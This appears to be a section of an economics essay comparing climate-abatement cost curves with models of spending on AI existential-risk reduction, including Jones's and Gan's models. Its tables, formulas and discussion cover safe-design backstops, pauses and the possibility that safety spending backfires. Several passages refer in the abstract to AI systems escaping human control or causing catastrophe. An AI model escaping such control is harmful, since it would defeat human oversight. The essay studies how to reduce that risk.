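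### The models side by side

In the next table, a unit is a ton of emissions in the climate models and a small cut in risk in the AI models. The third row is the DICE curve divided by a stock of knowledge, as in the research and learning models of Goulder and Mathai.

| Model | Cost of the first unit | Cost of the last unit | What makes protection cheaper | Whether past effort counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
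| DICE (2023) | Zero | The backstop price, about $696 a ton in 2020 | The date | No, apart from the limit on how fast the control rate can rise |
| DICE-PACE | Zero | The backstop price at pliability 0; at pliability 1 it depends on speed | The date | Yes, in proportion to pliability |
| DICE's curve with a knowledge stock | Zero | The backstop price divided by the stock | The date, research or use | Yes |
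| Jones | 1.4% of a year's GDP for 1% of the mitigable risk | Unlimited | Nothing | Only during the decade before the risk occurs |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) | 0.5% of a year's output for 1% of that year's hazard | 10% of output for the last 1%, which leaves nothing to consume | Nothing | No |
| Gan | Zero, starting from no dedicated research | Unlimited | The date and research | Yes |

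In all the climate models, the first ton costs nothing to abate and full abatement has a finite cost. None of the AI models lets people buy complete safety and still have something left to consume.

Gan's model combines the two shapes. His formula for the speed of learning, y, can be turned around to give the share of computing power that a lab must devote to safety research:

s = 5% × (2y − 1)²

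Learning at up to half the usual speed is free. Beyond that, the cost is a power function with an exponent of 2, close to the 2.6 in DICE, so the first bit of dedicated research costs almost nothing. The hazard falls exponentially with knowledge, as it does with spending in Jones's model, so it never reaches zero.

### One risk, two cost curves

To see how much the shape matters, suppose that removing half of the mitigable risk from AI costs one year's GDP, as in Jones's baseline. His exponential curve already passes through that point. The DICE curve does too if the control rate becomes the share of mitigable risk removed, m, and the coefficient is 2^2.6, or about 6.06 years of GDP:

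cost = 6.06 × m^2.6

The table compares this power curve with Jones's exponential. The last two columns give the cost of removing another 1% of the original mitigable risk, at the marginal rate at that point.

| Mitigable risk removed | Total cost, exponential (years of GDP) | Total cost, power curve (years of GDP) | Next 1%, exponential (share of a year's GDP) | Next 1%, power curve (share of a year's GDP) |
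|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.015 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 4.6 | 14% | 13% |
| 99% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 144% | 15.5% |
| 100% | Unlimited | 6.1 | Unlimited | 15.8% |

The curves agree at the halfway point and differ tenfold at 10%. On the power curve, complete removal costs about six years of GDP.

The first row shows why a planner with a DICE-type power curve always makes some effort, while one with Jones's exponential curve may make none. The first small cut in risk costs almost nothing on the power curve. On the exponential curve, at Jones's baseline risk of 1%, it costs more than twice what it is worth.

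With the power curve, people facing the same 1% risk would remove 13% of the mitigable risk and spend about 0.3% of GDP a year for ten years. The next table shows the same calculation for other levels of risk, keeping Jones's other baseline values.

| Risk with no spending | Spending per year, exponential | Mitigable risk removed | Spending per year, power curve | Mitigable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
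| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 0.007% of GDP | 3% |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 0.3% of GDP | 13% |
| 5% | 8.3% of GDP | 44% | 3.7% of GDP | 34% |
| 10% | 15.8% of GDP | 67% | 9.4% of GDP | 49% |

The ranking reverses as the risk grows. When between about 27% and 89% of the mitigable risk has been removed, the next cut is cheaper on the exponential curve, so a planner who faces a high risk spends more under that curve. Neither curve is the more cautious one at every level of risk.

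The data on AI don't favour either starting price. For emissions, engineers can at least debate a list of cheap measures. AI companies already do some safety work because customers want reliable products, so the cheapest protection may already be in place. In that case, the useful figure is the cost of the next improvement, which neither curve gives because both start at zero spending.

At high risks, choosing the wrong curve affects welfare less than it affects the budget. If the risk is 10% and the true curve is exponential, a planner who uses the power curve spends 9.4% of GDP instead of 15.8% but still gets about six-sevenths of the possible gain. In DICE, too, small departures from the best policy change welfare little.

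### What a backstop for AI risk would be

DICE's backstop supplies the same energy as fossil fuels without the emissions. A backstop for AI risk would have to provide the services of advanced AI without the danger, at a finite price.

One candidate for a backstop in AI safety is a verified safe design, meaning an AI system as capable as the dangerous ones, with reliable evidence that it will not escape human control. In Jones's formula, such a design would make it possible to remove the whole risk and would cap the cost of doing so. At his baseline risk of 1%, removing the whole risk is worth about 1.2 years of consumption, so people would pay up to about 11% of their income for ten years to get the design.

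*The Economics of p(doom)* estimates that people would be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption a year for complete safety. But a backstop price is what the technology costs, and nobody knows what a verified safe design would cost or whether one is possible.

The main difficulty in carrying climate models over to AI safety is verifying that a remedy works. Anyone can check that a wind turbine burns no fuel. Remedies for threats to everyone's life can also be checkable, as with asteroid deflection, which Chevalier compares with AI safety. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to the Earth but was big enough to destroy a city. Chevalier writes that with several years' warning, the chance of a successful deflection may eventually come close to certainty. Astronomers can also track each object. The estimated chance that one asteroid, 2024 YR4,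 would hit the Earth peaked at 3% in February 2025, before further observations lowered it.

AI developers can test a safety method on a weak model, but this is not equivalent to testing asteroid deflection on a harmless asteroid, because the danger from AI comes from abilities that weak models lack. A design that is safe at one level of capability may also be unsafe at the next, whereas solar panels stay carbon-free however many are installed.

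Everyone would also have to use the safe design. Suppose three companies each cause a third of the cumulative hazard in Gan's full-speed scenario, and two of them switch. The total hazard falls by two-thirds, but the chance of catastrophe falls only by half, from 75% to 37%. The third company might also win customers by offering a cheaper system. Climate policy has the same problem with countries that don't take part.

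The other candidate for a backstop is not building the dangerous systems at all, but this supplies a different service, or none. Similarly, a 75% fall in output could stop almost all emissions within five years, but it isn't a backstop technology because people would also lose the energy.

A backstop in DICE gets cheaper over time, but the price of not building AI could rise every year, because it is the value of the AI that people give up. If AI would raise growth from 3% to 30% a year, as in the optimistic assumption of *The Economics of p(doom)*, people who refused it would have less than a third of the possible output after five years.

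Pausing also leaves existing models in use, so it removes only the hazard of advancing to a stronger model, which is half of the total in Gan's full-speed scenario. If a company pauses in month 13, when its total hazard reaches the ceiling, and gives all its computing power to customers for a year, the chance of catastrophe during that year is still about 21% by Gan's equations. Withdrawing the existing models would remove this hazard too, if the company still controlled every copy, but customers would also lose today's services.

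Some uses of AI may have a partial backstop. A program that only reads X-rays could replace a general system for that task, much as solar power can replace coal in a power grid but not limestone in a cement works. Such substitutes would lower the cost of safety for narrow tasks, but they would not set a backstop price for tasks that still need a general system.

### Lessons about how to write the function

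The climate models suggest four changes to the AI formulas. None of the four depends on AI safety having a backstop.

The most important lesson from climate models is to let past effort lower present costs. Grubb and his co-authors showed how much this changes the optimal climate policy. In Jones's model, safety spending protects people from one risk at the end of one decade. Suppose instead that the same 1% risk returns at the end of each of the next three decades, and that methods developed in the first decade keep working. The first dollar of spending is then worth 79 cents to the 40-year-old in Jones's calibration, up from 42. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 1.3% per decade, compared with 2.4% in the original model. If half of the knowledge goes out of date every decade, the first dollar is worth 58 cents. Accumulated knowledge strengthens the case for early spending, but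 at a 1% risk the first dollar is still worth less than a dollar in both cases.

Modellers should also be wary of assuming that progress depends only on the date. This assumption encourages the planner in DICE to postpone abatement, which is the remedy, and the regulator in Gan's model to postpone stronger AI, which is the danger. In both models, this free improvement strongly influences the timing although nobody has measured it, so modellers should report results without it as well.

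Manufacturers learn to make solar panels more cheaply by building them, and each panel also cuts emissions. Learning from AI systems in use, however, requires running them, which adds to the hazard. Gan's equations include both the learning and the added hazard. On the full-speed path, a pause in which the lab only serves customers and learns from its existing models lowers the total risk until month 14.8 of 18 and raises it after that.

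A third change is to separate easy risks from hard ones. Cheap solar power says little about cement, and a single curve for both gives misleading results. The same problem can arise in Jones's model. Suppose the mitigable half of his 1% risk has two parts:

- An easy part of 0.2 percentage points, which a tenth of a year's GDP would halve.
- A hard part of 0.3 percentage points, which two years' GDP would halve.

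Dividing one year's GDP between the two parts of the risk in the best way removes about 49% of the mitigable risk, almost exactly what Jones assumes. The best level of spending is zero with his single curve, but with two parts it is about 0.7% of GDP a year for ten years, all on the easy part, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.92%.

This example also gives a reason to expect a steep start. If some dangers are much cheaper to remove than others, the combined curve starts with the cheap ones. But success with those would be poor evidence about the rest, and a company that extrapolated from it would be overconfident.

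The last change is to report results from several equations. Suppose a planner facing a 1% risk doesn't know whether the power curve or the exponential is true. If the exponential is true, spending 0.3% of GDP a year would produce a net loss of about $1,000 per person over the decade. If the power curve is true, spending nothing would forgo about $2,700 per person. A planner who wants to limit the worst mistake would therefore spend something, even though spending nothing is best under the exponential.

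Gan does something similar by testing his rules in ten versions of the safety technology. A pause that moves research computing power into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points, depending on the version. The effect of a monthly risk ceiling ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. The pause is more dependable, although the ceiling has the better best case. All ten versions come from one economist and share most of their equations, so they are a weaker test than independent models would be.

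### Where the comparison breaks down

Cuts in hazard don't add up the way cuts in tons of carbon dioxide do. A ton does the same harm wherever people emit it, so the savings from building a wind farm and insulating a house can be summed, apart from some interaction between measures. Two safety methods that each halve the hazard might together cut it by 75%, or by only half if they prevent the same failures.

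There is no agreement on which AI harms to count. Lashkari asks whether mass unemployment, a concentration of economic and political power, or the loss of fulfilment from work would be existential catastrophes too. Climate scientists can compare methane with carbon dioxide because both warm the planet, but there is no common scale for comparing extinction with a loss of political power.

AI harm has no unit comparable to a ton of carbon, so governments can't put a price on it in the same way. They can regulate computing power, which is easy to detect, but it is a poor measure of harm. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, and spend the revenue on safety research. This would be closer to a tax on all energy than to a tax on carbon. It would make safety research more expensive along with every other use of GPUs, although the revenue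 could make up for that.

The danger from AI also grows with the technology, whereas in DICE the cost of reaching zero emissions falls as a share of output even without climate policy. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over 18 months, even though the lab keeps learning. Delaying climate policy causes extra warming but lowers the cost of each later year of zero emissions relative to output, while an AI company that delays safety research faces a harder problem with less time left.

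An AI catastrophe would also end the chance to correct the policy. Climate planners who abate too little can abate more later, and some of the damage is reversible. In the models of AI risk, extinction or loss of control is final, but the planner still weighs it by its probability, like any other loss. Lashkari raises an alternative, ambiguity aversion, in which the planner chooses the action with the best outcome under the worst plausible probability. That rule would favour more safety spending if the worst plausible probability of catastrophe is high, but it would give great influence to whoever decides which probabilities are plausible.

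Safety work is hard to separate from the pace of AI development. Lashkari points out that Jones models the two choices separately. In the 2024 model, people choose how intensively to use AI, and in the 2025 model they choose how much to spend on safety. Lashkari sketches a combined model in which people make both choices in every period while they learn about the danger. Separating abatement from output is easier in DICE, because a wind farm supplies the same electricity as a coal plant.

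Gan's companion paper gives an example of how much this matters for costs. A lab can take extra computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers removes 0.084 of cumulative hazard for each unit of lost services. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow but delays better services. This removes 0.062 per unit if customers can use all the computing power freed when development ends, and 0.111 if they can use none of it. A single cost curve can't represent this, because the cost of the same safety research depends on what the lab gives up and what happens years later.

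A pause can lower the risk even when safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps growing during a 12-month pause at the start, so the lab passes through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Gan warns that the result depends on the assumption that the hazard of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If faster advances are disproportionately dangerous, the pause could increase the risk.

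### Why the precedent could mislead

All the climate models assume that spending on abatement reduces emissions. They differ on how much and how soon, but in none of them does more spending do harm. AI safety spending might do harm. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, asks how much risk a dollar removes. (Three "ooms", or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a thousand.) The commenter notes that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of having increased it, and would be very concerned about the overall effect of spending $100 billion a year.

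This objection is serious because safety spending could plausibly increase risk. Methods that make an AI system easier to control also make it more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety programme removes 0.25 percentage points of a 1% risk, but also leads to better products that draw another company into the race, which adds 0.3 points. The risk rises to 1.05%. Neither the exponential nor the power curve can produce this result with any parameters.

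Most climate models overestimated the cost of solar power and batteries, but that doesn't mean today's estimates of AI safety costs are also too high. The costs of nuclear power and carbon capture did not fall, and nobody knows which of these technologies AI safety will resemble. Governments that overestimate the cost of clean energy cut emissions too slowly for some years, whereas an AI company that underestimates the cost of safety might build a dangerous system in the belief that it can fix the problems cheaply afterwards.

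Readers could also trust weak numbers too much because they come from a familiar formula. Later papers on AI could adopt Jones's exponential because it is already in the literature, as other climate models adopted DICE's backstop price, and economists would learn nothing new about costs from the papers' agreement. Lashkari still argues for writing such models. He praises Jones for a simple and transparent analysis and warns against abandoning important problems for lack of data.

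These objections are a good reason not to borrow numbers from climate economics, such as DICE's exponent or the learning rate of solar panels, but they count less against borrowing the criticisms made of its models. Grubb and his co-authors criticised DICE for what its cost curve left out, and Jones's formula similarly leaves out the possibility that safety spending backfires. An economist could add a term to the formula that raises the risk as total spending grows, and then report how large that term would have to be for the best level of spending to fall to zero.
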